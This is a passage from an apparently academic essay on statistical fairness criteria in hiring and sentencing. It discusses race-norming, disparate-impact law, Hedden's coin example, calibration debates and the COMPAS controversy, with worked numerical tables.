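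Those who regard such corrections as discrimination can point out that a raw score of 300 became 79 or 38 depending only on the applicant's race. That fits the definition of direct discrimination, which does not require malice. Gottfredson stresses that for each person referred because of the adjustment, someone with a higher score was not referred, and she accuses the committee of giving that person's interests no weight.

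Defenders answer that using unadjusted scores treats equally good workers unequally, and that the adjustment removes an advantage that the test's errors gave to the higher-scoring group. Some philosophical accounts of wrongful discrimination support them. An agency that counts everyone's interests equally and concludes that errors should be shared more evenly is not necessarily showing the disrespect that Eidelson objects to. The adjustment also does not obviously demean white applicants in Hellman's sense. It seems that race-norming is direct discrimination as the law defines it, and that whether it is also morally wrong depends on which account of wrongful discrimination one accepts.

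The Supreme Court faced a related question in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used an examination to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion. White candidates did better than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a claim of indirect discrimination. The Court held that throwing them out was direct discrimination. An employer may take such action because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for indirect discrimination, and New Haven did not. A low impact ratio was not enough, because the city also needed good evidence that the examination was not job-related or that the city had refused an equally good alternative with less impact.

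In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, Patty and Penn (2022) use the case to illustrate a general conflict in which reducing indirect discrimination can require direct discrimination, and vice versa. Their claim holds for corrections that score people differently by race, but less clearly for changes that apply to everyone, such as replacing a poor test with a better one.

The Court expressly left open whether fear of liability for indirect discrimination could ever justify race-based action under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court had only postponed the "evil day" when it would have to decide whether the law on indirect discrimination was constitutional.

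In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 federal hiring guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to make decisions by race. The guidelines belong to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. Under the opinion, indirect discrimination is unlawful only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Unequal selection rates could then be used as evidence of discrimination but would not be unlawful in themselves. The opinion also treats aptitude tests as presumptively job-related, so an employer using raw GATB scores would start with a strong defense even with an impact ratio of 0.38.

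The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject this reading. In the abstract of their reply, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that Title VII forbids unjustified barriers but does not require racial proportions, and that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. The history of the GATB partly supports both sides. If Gottfredson is right, fear of liability under the doctrine led the Employment Service to race-norm, and EEOC staff later threatened to sue several large companies unless they did the same. But Congress responded by banning race-norming and, in the same Act, wrote indirect discrimination into the statute, so it evidently thought employers could obey both rules.

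The opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's note to employers. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines. An employer whose test produced the carpenters' figures today could still face a private suit for indirect discrimination, and would break the 1991 ban if it responded by adding points to Black applicants' scores. It could lawfully gather evidence that the test predicts performance, or look for a test that predicts it better. It is more contentious whether a developer may deliberately choose a model with less adverse impact before anyone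 has been scored, since the opinion counts even race-neutral measures as discrimination when their purpose is to change the racial balance.

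## Coins in two rooms: is any statistical criterion necessary for fairness?

No realistic test could have met every criterion for the two groups of carpenters, because their base rates differed. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden argues that most of the criteria are not necessary for fairness, because a perfectly fair predictor can violate ten of the eleven he considers, even when base rates are equal. If he is right, the impossibility of meeting every criterion doesn't show that some unfairness is unavoidable.

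### A predictor that only reads labels

Hedden imagines a collection of coins, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person receives a coin at random and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. To predict whose coins will land heads, the predictor reads each person's label, reports that number as their score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In the comparison with hiring, people whose coins land heads are qualified, and a prediction of heads corresponds to selection.

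In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten people have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. Hedden supposes for simplicity that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Room A then has nine heads from the first group and one from the second, and room B has six and four. The base rate is therefore 10 out of 20 in both rooms, but the rooms differ in almost every other way.

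| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (predicted heads among all) | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| False negative rate (rejected among heads people) | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False positive rate (selected among tails people) | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Heads people among those selected | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Heads people among those rejected | 1 of 8 = 12.5% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
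| Mistakes among all | 4 of 20 = 20% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Number selected divided by number of heads people | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Each row corresponds to a proposed criterion, and the predictor violates all ten. Thorndike proposed the last one for employment tests. Only calibration within groups holds, because a coin labelled 0.6 has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads in either room.

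The impact ratio is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. An auditor who compared only selection rates would therefore probably find no reason to investigate, even though the predictor misses heads people in room B four times as often as in room A.

### The argument

Hedden's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair predictor violates it.
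2. The predictor that reads the labels is perfectly fair.
3. That predictor violates all ten criteria in the table.
4. Therefore, none of the ten is necessary for fairness.

The first premise only spells out what "necessary" means, and the third is arithmetic. Critics must therefore either reject the second premise or accept the conclusion and argue that it matters less than it seems.

Hedden defends the second premise by noting that the predictions depend only on the label, not on the room. The label is clearly the relevant feature and is not a proxy for the room, and no other method would predict better. He is also concerned specifically with unfairness to individuals because of their group membership. An interviewer who marks someone down for poor eye contact may be unfair to that person without being unfair in this sense, as long as eye contact is unrelated to the person's group.

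Writing about criminal trials, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2023) distinguish equal error rates from the requirement that innocent people not face a higher risk of conviction because they belong to a profiled group. The same distinction applies to the coin case. Heads people in room B face a higher risk of rejection than heads people in room A, but not because they are in room B. Anyone who carried a coin labelled 0.4 into room A would be rejected there too.

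One might object that guessing how coins will land has no stakes, so it can't be unfair. Hedden answers that this concedes that the predictor is fair. He adds that predictions and beliefs can wrong people even if nobody acts on them, as when someone at a club assumes that a Black guest is a member of staff. Even if prizes and penalties depended on the predictions, he thinks nobody would be treated unfairly on the basis of their room.

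If the argument works, it also rules out the weaker claim that violating one of these criteria always makes a system somewhat less fair, since Hedden's predictor is supposed to be perfectly fair. Some philosophers still think a formal criterion can settle part of the question. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, for example, Hinsch (2026) separates procedural fairness from distributive justice and argues that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion. Equal predictive value, one of the ten criteria, also faces a counterexample from hiring. In the imaginary job market discussed next, an apparently fair employer violates it.

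### Clear cases and borderline cases

Most people in room A have coins whose chance of heads is far from 0.5, while everyone in room B has a coin whose chance is close to 0.5. The people in room B are therefore harder to predict, and the same rule makes more mistakes about them.

Economists and computer scientists call this the problem of infra-marginality. On one view, fair selection depends on how an employer treats marginal cases, so the least promising woman selected should be exactly as promising as the least promising man. Error rates and predictive values also depend on applicants further from the cut-off. If one group contains many outstanding applicants, a larger share of those selected from it will do well, even if the employer applied the same standard to everybody.

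Hiring could produce a table just like Hedden's. Suppose a firm knows a lot about graduates of a few familiar universities and little about other applicants. Its scores for the graduates will spread towards 0 and 1, while its scores for the others will bunch in the middle.

But the coins in room B really are unpredictable, so no research could improve on a label of 0.6, whereas an applicant's middling score often means only that the employer hasn't found out much about her. If the firm could cheaply learn more and doesn't, applicants from unfamiliar universities seem to have a complaint about that failure, and the unequal error rates are a symptom of it. Infra-marginality explains how such a gap can arise under a uniform standard, but it doesn't settle whether the employer should have gathered better evidence.

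### Rooms have no history

Hedden admits that rooms are unlike races or sexes. Nobody has oppressed the people of room B, and being in a room doesn't influence which coin a person holds, whereas race and sex affect schooling, careers and other inputs to a hiring model. He replies that the case need not be realistic, because one exception is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

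He also offers a more realistic version. It involves real people, with features they may have acquired through injustice, and a calibrated predictor of some real behaviour. The people are randomly assigned to two rooms. The predictor may violate the same ten criteria, but nobody suffers unfairness because of the room they are in.

This reply succeeds against the claim that fairness requires equal error rates between any two groups. A critic can retreat to the narrower claim that it requires them between groups with a history of unequal treatment, and the rooms example is no evidence against that. The narrower claim is a serious objection because Hedden defines unfairness in virtue of group membership partly in causal terms. He can call his predictor fair because the room does not cause or explain anyone's score, but he often cannot say the same of race.

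If someone dealt these 40 coins at random into two rooms of 20, this exact split would come up about once in 138 billion attempts. Milder imbalances would also violate the criteria, so this doesn't undermine the argument. But random assignment rarely produces large gaps between large groups, so an auditor who finds one between thousands of men and thousands of women has good reason to look for a cause.

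Other counterexamples do involve race and sex. Fleisher collects several in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. In one, by the philosopher Clinton Castro, a city has a limited supply of free anger-management counselling and offers it to defendants at high risk of committing violence while on bail. Men are much more likely to commit such violence, and the predictor is calibrated but imperfect. The city will therefore offer unnecessary counselling to a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women. This violates equal false positive rates, but it is hard to see whom it wrongs. The narrower claim must therefore be restricted further, at least to decisions in which the error harms the person concerned. Rejecting a qualified applicant is such an error, so the counselling case leaves open whether equal false negative rates are necessary in hiring.

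### Are people different from coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) offer a more ambitious reply in *People are not coins*. They distinguish two ways of arriving at a probability. One can toss a single coin a thousand times, or toss a thousand similar coins once each. Likewise, a prediction about a person can rest on her own record or on what happened to similar people. A car insurer might set a driver's premium using only her own past driving, or the accident records of people of her age and sex.

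Viganò and colleagues think the difference matters morally. They appeal to the principle that we should treat people as individuals, which several philosophers defend in different forms. On their reading, judging someone by what similar people have done treats her as a specimen of a type. This is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons can outweigh the wrong. For instance, a doctor may rightly rely on statistics about a patient's group to save the patient's life.

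They argue that because Hedden's labels belong to individual coins, he has shown only that a prediction based on an individual's own chances can be fair while violating the criteria. Nearly all machine learning, they add, uses other people's data and therefore needs a justification. That justification might succeed only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, and equal error rates might be what makes it proportionate. So equal error rates could still be necessary for fairness in most real systems.

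Viganò and colleagues compare Hedden's mistake to seeing a healthy red whale and concluding that no kind of whale has to be blue to be healthy. Their logic is sound, but it shows only that equal error rates could be necessary for some kinds of prediction. They do not argue that equal error rates *are* necessary for predictions from other people's data, and the principle they rely on gives little support to that claim. If a model uses strangers' careers to assess an applicant, having equal error rates across groups does not make it treat that applicant more as an individual.

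The distinction is also less clear than it looks. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer has argued that individual evidence depends on generalisations too. An employer who gives an applicant a trial task looks only at that applicant's work, but must assume that people who do well on such tasks usually do well in the job. Viganò and colleagues answer that one can generalise from a person's own past to her future without comparing her with anyone. That is possible for a driver with a long record, but seldom for someone applying for her first job.

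Fleisher tries to revise Hedden's case to meet the objection. In the new version, the coins come from factory runs in which every coin has the same bias, and someone labels each coin according to how others from its run have landed. A society then uses the coins to distribute scarce goods by lottery. The predictor now relies on data about other cases and affects people's lives, yet it still seems fair. I doubt that this would persuade a committed defender of the principle, who could say that the inference is still about coins and that nobody has judged a person by other people's conduct. But the revised case does suggest that using data about other cases is harmless in itself, and that any wrong must come from using it to judge people.

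### What counts as a mistake?

The philosopher David Gray Grant instead defends a revised form of equal error rates. In the ordinary version, someone with a 0.6 coin that lands tails is a false positive. But one could count a person as qualified if her coin is more likely than not to land heads, however it actually lands. The predictor then classifies everyone in the two rooms correctly, so both error rates are zero in both rooms and the coin case is no longer a counterexample.

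This change makes sense for employment. A firm that hires an excellent applicant has not made a mistake if she later falls ill and performs badly. Whether she deserved the job depended on her abilities when she was hired, not on her later performance. Fleisher describes Grant's version as close to luck egalitarianism, a family of views on which people should not do worse than others through luck alone.

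The revised criterion is also usefully demanding, because an employer can violate it even while weighing the evidence impartially. If poverty or prejudice has left capable people with unimpressive records, an employer who relies on those records will misclassify more of them. But an auditor sees performance ratings and dismissals, not underlying chances of success. She would have to estimate those chances with a model, which could share the faults of the one she is auditing. So the criterion may well be necessary for fairness, but the error rates she can calculate are only an indirect guide to whether a system meets it.

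### The case for calibration

Calibration survives the thought experiment, but that does not show that fairness requires it. Hedden also argues that without calibration, the same score would be different evidence for different groups. If a score of 7 meant a 70 per cent chance of success for men but 60 per cent for women, a recruiter who knew this would have reason to prefer a man to a woman with the same score.

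Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, reaches a similar view. In his example, the organisers of a caving trip must exclude anyone over six feet tall, but they know only the length of each person's stride. A man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall, and the organisers exclude everyone whose stride exceeds a certain length. They wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who are short enough, but 40 of the 80 men who are. The error rates differ because men are taller on average, so more of them are near or above the cut-off, not because the rule overestimates men's height. Equalising the rates would require excluding some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall.

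Long concludes that fairness requires calibration and an appropriate threshold, and that equal false positive rates are irrelevant. His argument seems strong when the differences between groups don't result from injustice, as with height. But someone who thinks that decisions should not compound injustice will want more than a uniform threshold when the base rates result from it.

Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden describes unlabelled coins that all have a bias of 0.1 in room A and 0.3 in room B, so calibrated scores are possible only by looking at which room a person is in. He says that if he had to choose, he would drop the requirement to ignore group membership. American employers cannot make that choice for race, because the 1991 ban on race-norming prohibits adjusting test scores by race, even to make them more accurate.

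Fleisher also gives direct counterexamples. In one, a city must decide which houses need treatment for lead paint. Black homeowners are more likely to have it, missing a contaminated house could poison a child, and treatment is cheap, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. A score of 10 then indicates a higher chance of lead in a Black-owned house than in a white-owned one, which violates calibration, but every house gets treated and nobody has a reasonable complaint. Hedden could answer that such a score is an instruction and not a prediction, but vendors' scores are often a mixture of the two. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues more broadly that we do not consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

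### Eva's base-rate tracking

Calibration is not sufficient for fairness. The philosopher Benjamin Eva imagines a bank that scores loan applicants purely by postcode to avoid lending to Black people. If Black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated by race. An employer could do the same with applicants' addresses.

Eva proposes another criterion, *base-rate tracking*, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The idea is that an algorithm should treat groups differently only to the extent that they really differ.

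Suppose a vendor's software gives each applicant a score of either 0.9 or 0.1. In both groups, 60 per cent of applicants who score 0.9 are qualified, as are 40 per cent of those who score 0.1. The scores satisfy sufficiency, a weaker condition than calibration, because applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they are in. Suppose also that 80 of 100 people in group a score 0.9, but only 20 of 100 in group b do.

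| | Group a | Group b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| Average score | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

The scores exaggerate the gap between the groups fourfold, so they violate base-rate tracking. This criterion adds nothing when scores are calibrated in the full sense, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. The coin predictor therefore satisfies it, with an average of 0.5 in both rooms, and the bank would too if it reported its probabilities honestly.

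The lead paint case counts against base-rate tracking as a necessary condition for fairness, because average scores are the same although base rates differ. Fleisher also reports a counterexample from Grant, in which a credit model overestimates the risk of some Black applicants, but only those so safe that they all get their loans anyway. Base-rate tracking also inherits the biases of the label, as does every criterion that refers to who is "actually" qualified.

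### Which group does a score speak for?

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) disputes the claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not others. In Hu's example, everyone has a score of 8, and the eight groups below are equally large. The figures show the share of each group with the predicted outcome.

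| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Averaging the rows gives 80 per cent each for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. The score is therefore calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex, because the average is 92.5 per cent for men and 67.5 per cent for women.

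Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her score of 8 suggests an 80 per cent chance if we consider only her race or only her age, 67.5 per cent if we consider only her gender, and 70 per cent if we consider all three. A recruiter can't tell from calibration by race which figure to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have not agreed on a general solution. Checking calibration for more groups helps only up to a point. For any predictor that makes mistakes, one can define a group of exactly the people it got wrong, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group.

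A defender might say that calibration was only meant to protect people from unfairness as members of a particular group, such as women. Hu replies that software that combines hundreds of features does not usually score anyone *as* a woman. She adds that it is little comfort to Emily that white people's scores are accurate on average.

Hu's argument seems to undermine the reassurance that vendors and some philosophers take from calibration. It gives less support to the claim that miscalibration is harmless. A recruiter who learns that women who score 8 do worse than men who score 8 still has an incentive to discount women's scores, whatever the right probability for Emily is. Hu accepts that calibration might matter for some other reason and could serve as a diagnostic. The problem also affects the other criteria when people use them to draw conclusions about individuals. A false negative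 rate of 10 per cent for women does not mean that each qualified woman had a 10 per cent chance of rejection.

### Violations as evidence

Given so many counterexamples, it seems best to treat the criteria as evidence, as Hellman treats unequal ratios between the two error rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King treat unequal ratios as prima facie evidence that someone cared less about one group than another. The coins show that such evidence can mislead, since the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B even though the predictor applied the same threshold to everybody.

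Fleisher argues that the criteria serve mainly as evidence. Fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt, even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's fingerprints can be on a stolen knife. Similarly, a violated criterion can be good evidence of unfairness without being necessary or sufficient for it. The impossibility results therefore need not imply that fairness is impossible, because pieces of evidence can conflict. One piece can outweigh another, or further facts can show that one of them was irrelevant.

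A rival view is that in each context some statistical criterion is necessary for fairness. Fleisher objects that one can usually construct a new counterexample in the same context, for example by supposing that a school gives aid to every pupil instead of trying to predict who needs it. More fundamentally, he argues that the same figures can come from intentional discrimination, negligence or an innocent process, so they cannot be what makes a system wrong. People who agree with Lippert-Rasmussen that discrimination is wrong because of its harm may not accept this, because for them a lower selection rate can be part of that harm.

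The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the result would be if the system were unfair than if it were fair. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a hiring tool treats women unfairly, then finds that it rejects qualified women much more often than qualified men. If she would expect such a gap in 60 per cent of unfair tools and 20 per cent of fair ones, her estimate should rise to 50 per cent. If she would expect the gap equally often in both, her estimate should stay at 25 per cent.

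Infra-marginality is one thing that could make the gap equally likely either way, and an auditor can sometimes test for it. With calibrated scores, the expected false negative rate is the sum of the rejected people's scores divided by the sum of everyone's scores. This is 1/10 for room A and 4/10 for room B, which exactly match the actual rates. The gap could be predicted from the labels alone, so it is no further evidence about the predictor. A gap well beyond what the scores imply would be much better evidence that something is wrong. Even when the scores account for the gap, the auditor should ask why one group's applicants are so hard to tell apart, and whether the employer could have learned more about them.

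The evidence is weak if it rests on a handful of people, if the performance ratings come from managers who may be biased, or if nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done, as is usual in hiring. It is stronger if the gap persists across jobs and years, if the groups have a history of unequal treatment, and if the model relies on features that have little to do with the work but a lot to do with sex or race. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a nebulous relationship with what happens to people, which is a reason for caution about any conclusion drawn from the software alone. Recruiters may, for example, ignore its scores or follow them for only some applicants.

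Meeting a criterion is evidence too, but it loses its value if the developer has adjusted the software to meet it. One could equalise the error rates in the two rooms by deliberately misjudging more people in room A, which would help nobody in room B. Fleisher calls this news management, because it changes the evidence of unfairness without changing its causes. If a vendor adjusts every model until selection rates are equal, fair and unfair models will both pass, and an auditor will learn from the equal rates only that the adjustment worked.

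## An imaginary job market: does a criterion mean the same in hiring as in court?

Hedden's coin predictor applies one rule to everybody, yet its error rates differ between the two rooms. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a hiring committee that also applies one rule to everybody, but its error rates are equal and its predictive values differ widely. He uses the committee to question the defence that the makers of COMPAS gave when journalists accused the tool of racial bias.

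### The committee

Five hundred men and 500 women apply for a position. Past sexism kept women from getting the experience the job requires, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. The committee reads the applications and discusses them without using a formula. Among both men and women, it correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

| | Men | Women |
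|---|---|---|
| Qualified and approved | 162 | 18 |
| Qualified but rejected | 18 | 2 |
| Unqualified but approved | 32 | 48 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 288 | 432 |
| Base rate | 180 of 500 = 36% | 20 of 500 = 4% |
| Selection rate | 194 of 500 = 38.8% | 66 of 500 = 13.2% |
| False negative rate | 18 of 180 = 10% | 2 of 20 = 10% |
| False positive rate | 32 of 320 = 10% | 48 of 480 = 10% |
| Qualified among those approved | 162 of 194 = 84% | 18 of 66 = 27% |
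| Qualified among those rejected | 18 of 306 = 5.9% | 2 of 434 = 0.5% |

The impact ratio is 0.34, and an approved man is three times as likely to be qualified as an approved woman. Lippert-Rasmussen nevertheless finds no unfair bias in the committee. Changing only an applicant's sex would not have changed the verdict. Résumé experiments test for this, and the committee would pass. To close the gap in predictive value, the committee would have to start treating men and women differently.

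Lippert-Rasmussen calls the gap a lack of calibration, but he defines calibration as the share of approved people who are qualified, which for a yes-or-no judgment is equal predictive value. The makers of COMPAS, by contrast, were defending a ten-point score. If the committee's verdict is treated as a score with only two values, it fails even sufficiency, because approved men have an 84 per cent chance of being qualified and approved women have a 27 per cent chance. But a verdict does not state a probability, so the case is a weaker objection to requiring calibration within groups for scores that do.

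Ignoring sex equalises error rates here, whereas ignoring the room did not do so for the coins, because the evidence relates to the truth differently in the two cases. A coin's label determines its chance of landing heads in either room, so people with the same evidence are equally likely to be "qualified", and the scores are calibrated. In the job market, being qualified determines an applicant's chance of impressing the committee, as if everyone took a trial task that 90 per cent of competent people and 10 per cent of incompetent people pass. Equally qualified people then have equal chances, and the error rates match. Real hiring tools seldom fit either pattern exactly, so a developer who removes sex from the data can't count on calibration or equal error rates.

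### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and American courts use the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It does not use race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, counting 5 and above as high risk. Long reports that among defendants whom police did not rearrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.9 per cent) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5 per cent) had high-risk scores. Among those whom police did rearrest, 28.0 per cent of Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants had low-risk scores.

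Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, accepted these numbers but replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. The error rates and base rates imply that, among defendants with high-risk scores, police rearrested about 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants, so predictive values were also fairly close. Lippert-Rasmussen reads Northpointe as holding that calibration was both necessary and sufficient for fairness.

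Put beside the job market, this defence produces a trilemma:

- Unequal predictive value does not amount to unfair bias in hiring.
- Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
- Unequal predictive value does amount to unfair bias in sentencing.

Any two of these claims rule out the remaining one, so at least one has to go.

Someone might give up the claim about hiring and say that the committee is biased against men. They might point out that experiments on bias usually assume that sex is unrelated to qualifications, whereas here a man is nine times as likely as a woman to be qualified. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that the committee would seem just as unbiased if it knew nothing about the base rates. He adds that if it gave every man five extra points, men could still claim to be victims of bias as long as approved men were more likely to be qualified than approved women. His point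 can be taken further, because no amount of leniency towards men would remove this supposed grievance. Even if the committee approved all 500 men, 36 per cent of them would be qualified, compared with 27 per cent of approved women.

A stricter standard for women could remove it. Suppose a statistician replaces the verdicts with calibrated probabilities of being qualified, 0.84 for an approved man and 0.27 for an approved woman. An employer who hires everyone above 0.5 will then hire 194 men and no women, rejecting all 20 qualified women. It is hard to believe that fairness to men requires this. A defender of calibration could say that the employer should first find out more about the 66 approved women. That is good advice, but its aim is accuracy, which calibration does not require.

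Another possible response is that hiring and sentencing differ, perhaps because COMPAS is an algorithm. Suppose a committee fills one opening and a program fills another, with identical verdicts on identical applicants. Lippert-Rasmussen finds it incredible that anyone could complain of unfair bias in one case and not in the other. It also doesn't seem decisive that courts belong to the state, since the state also hires people, or that applicants offer evidence about themselves, since an employer could instead judge them by statistics about similar people. He is not persuaded by the contrast between punishment as a harm and hiring as a benefit either, because one can describe avoiding prison as a benefit and a job can turn out badly. This last argument is too quick, because redescribing prison does not change who suffers when a prediction is wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen admits that he has not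 proved the two contexts equivalent, only put the burden of proof on those who think they differ.

### Long's argument turned round

Lippert-Rasmussen prefers to give up the claim about sentencing, though he is less sure of this than of the need to judge hiring and sentencing consistently. He reaches this view using an argument that Long had made against equal false positive rates.

Long imagines a teacher grading papers from two discussion sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and ten deserve a B. In section 2, ten deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher's Bs are correct 80 per cent of the time in both sections. Section 1 gets ten Bs, of which two are mistakes, and section 2 gets 20 Bs, of which four are mistakes. So 10 per cent of the papers that deserved an A in section 1 got a B (2 of 20), compared with 40 per cent in section 2 (4 of 10).

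Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that being in that section made the mistake four times as likely. Long thinks that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section, because the same paper would have received the same grade in section 1. If the teacher had been slightly harsher in section 1, giving 12 Bs of which three were mistakes, Filbert would have had reason to prefer section 2, even though its false positive rate would still have been higher (40 per cent against 15). Long concludes that if unequal rates give nobody a reason to wish to be in the other group, nobody can complain of procedural unfairness because of them, and the inequality alone does not make the procedure unfair.

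The same reasoning works against equal predictive value. An unqualified man whom the committee rejected would have had the same 10 per cent chance of approval as an unqualified woman, so he has weak grounds to complain that so many of the approved women were unqualified. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore revises the claim about sentencing to say that unequal predictive value is unfair there *unless* it merely reflects different base rates. The revised claim is consistent with the other two.

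In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, a later version of the argument, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) allows that perhaps neither criterion defines fairness. He also accepts that miscalibration can be a good indicator of unfairness, for example when people stereotype minority men as dangerous and those men reoffend less often than others with the same score.

In both uses of the argument, we imagine someone changing groups while everything else about them stays the same. But if a Black defendant had been white, he would probably also have had better schooling, a better job and a safer neighbourhood, and so perhaps a lower score. Lippert-Rasmussen raises this worry and answers that the narrow comparison is the right one for complaints about procedure, while the wider one may matter for social justice. That is reasonable, but it means neither he nor Long has shown that a Black defendant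 has no complaint at all.

### Hinsch's single test

Wilfried Hinsch also separates procedure from social justice but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He holds that a procedure treats people equally only if its predictive values are the same across groups, both for those it selects and for those it rejects. He defended error rates in 2023 and now considers that a mistake.

His main reason is that the employer doesn't know which applicants are qualified. An error rate describes people already known to be qualified or unqualified, and an employer who knew that would not need a prediction. The employer does know the prediction, and a sound estimate should use all the available evidence. Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows that he isn't carrying a bomb. The passenger can work out his risk of a false alarm from the false positive rate, but the security staff can't, because they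 don't know that he is harmless. Hinsch denies that people must always act on what others know about themselves. He adds that job applicants are often as uncertain about their future performance as employers are.

He also has a practical worry that, if both criteria are equally valid, developers can optimise whichever suits them commercially and still claim to meet a legal standard of non-discrimination. He calls this "fairness shopping".

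Hinsch's test works well when a tool predicts less accurately for one group. He notes that assessments of cognitive ability often predict women's performance less well than men's, and attributes this to a shortage of data on women in leadership positions. But if we apply the test to Lippert-Rasmussen's committee, the victims of its unequal treatment would, awkwardly, be the men. Hinsch is chiefly concerned with undeserved disadvantage, which in hiring means wrongful rejection, and 5.9 per cent of the rejected men were qualified, compared with 0.5 per cent of the rejected women.

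Hinsch argues that unequal error rates may only reflect different base rates, and that an auditor has to look at predictive values to find out whether a procedure is biased. But predictive values can also differ only because base rates do, as in the imaginary job market, where the equal error rates show that the committee treats equally qualified people alike. Hinsch's point about what employers know is stronger, but it better supports using predictive values to make decisions than using them as the only test of fairness.

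Hinsch could reply that the committee should have taken sex into account. He rejects always hiding protected characteristics from a model, and he thinks sex may count as one predictor among many when it does predict performance. In the imaginary job market, that would mean holding the effects of past sexism against the 20 women who became qualified in spite of it. Hinsch would treat this as a question of distributive justice, which requires that burdens on individuals be proportionate and that the overall distribution of benefits and burdens be just. He also thinks each person has a claim that the groups she belongs to get a fair opportunity to advance their members' interests. To him, this suggests proportional representation in positions such as senior management, whose holders make decisions that profoundly affect other people's lives. On his view, an employer could pass the procedural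 test and still face a serious objection about how few women it hires.

### Two readings of one principle

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, do not think that either criterion is correct in general. They propose a principle from which each follows under different moral assumptions. People who are equally deserving should have the same expected benefit, whichever socially salient group they belong to:

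E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j)

Here U is the benefit, G is the group, and J is whatever justifies giving one person more than another, such as merit or need. The principle has to hold for every pair of groups and every level of J. Loi and his co-authors offer it as a necessary but not sufficient condition of fairness.

If being qualified justifies getting a job, and the job is the benefit, the principle requires equal error rates. Lippert-Rasmussen's committee meets this requirement. The principle requires equal predictive value instead only if the decision is the justification and the later outcome is the benefit. The two readings are incompatible because they reverse these roles.

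The swapped reading sounds odd, and Loi and colleagues illustrate it with an unusual case. A company lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and recommends racing only to those it thinks unlikely to have a fatal crash. Suppose people who receive this recommendation deserve to survive, while those who ignore a warning have no comparable claim. Then men and women who are told to race should be equally likely to survive. Loi and colleagues concede that they chose this moral theory to fit the example, and that fairness may rarely require equal predictive value in real cases. If the benefit depends on both the decision and the outcome, their principle may require neither criterion.

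A small change to the job market makes the swapped reading more natural. Suppose that approval is advice to leave one's present job for a trial post, and that the firm dismisses anyone who proves unqualified. Of those who follow the advice, 162 of the 194 men keep the new job, but only 18 of the 66 women do. The women now have a strong complaint about unequal predictive value, even though the committee's error rates are still equal.

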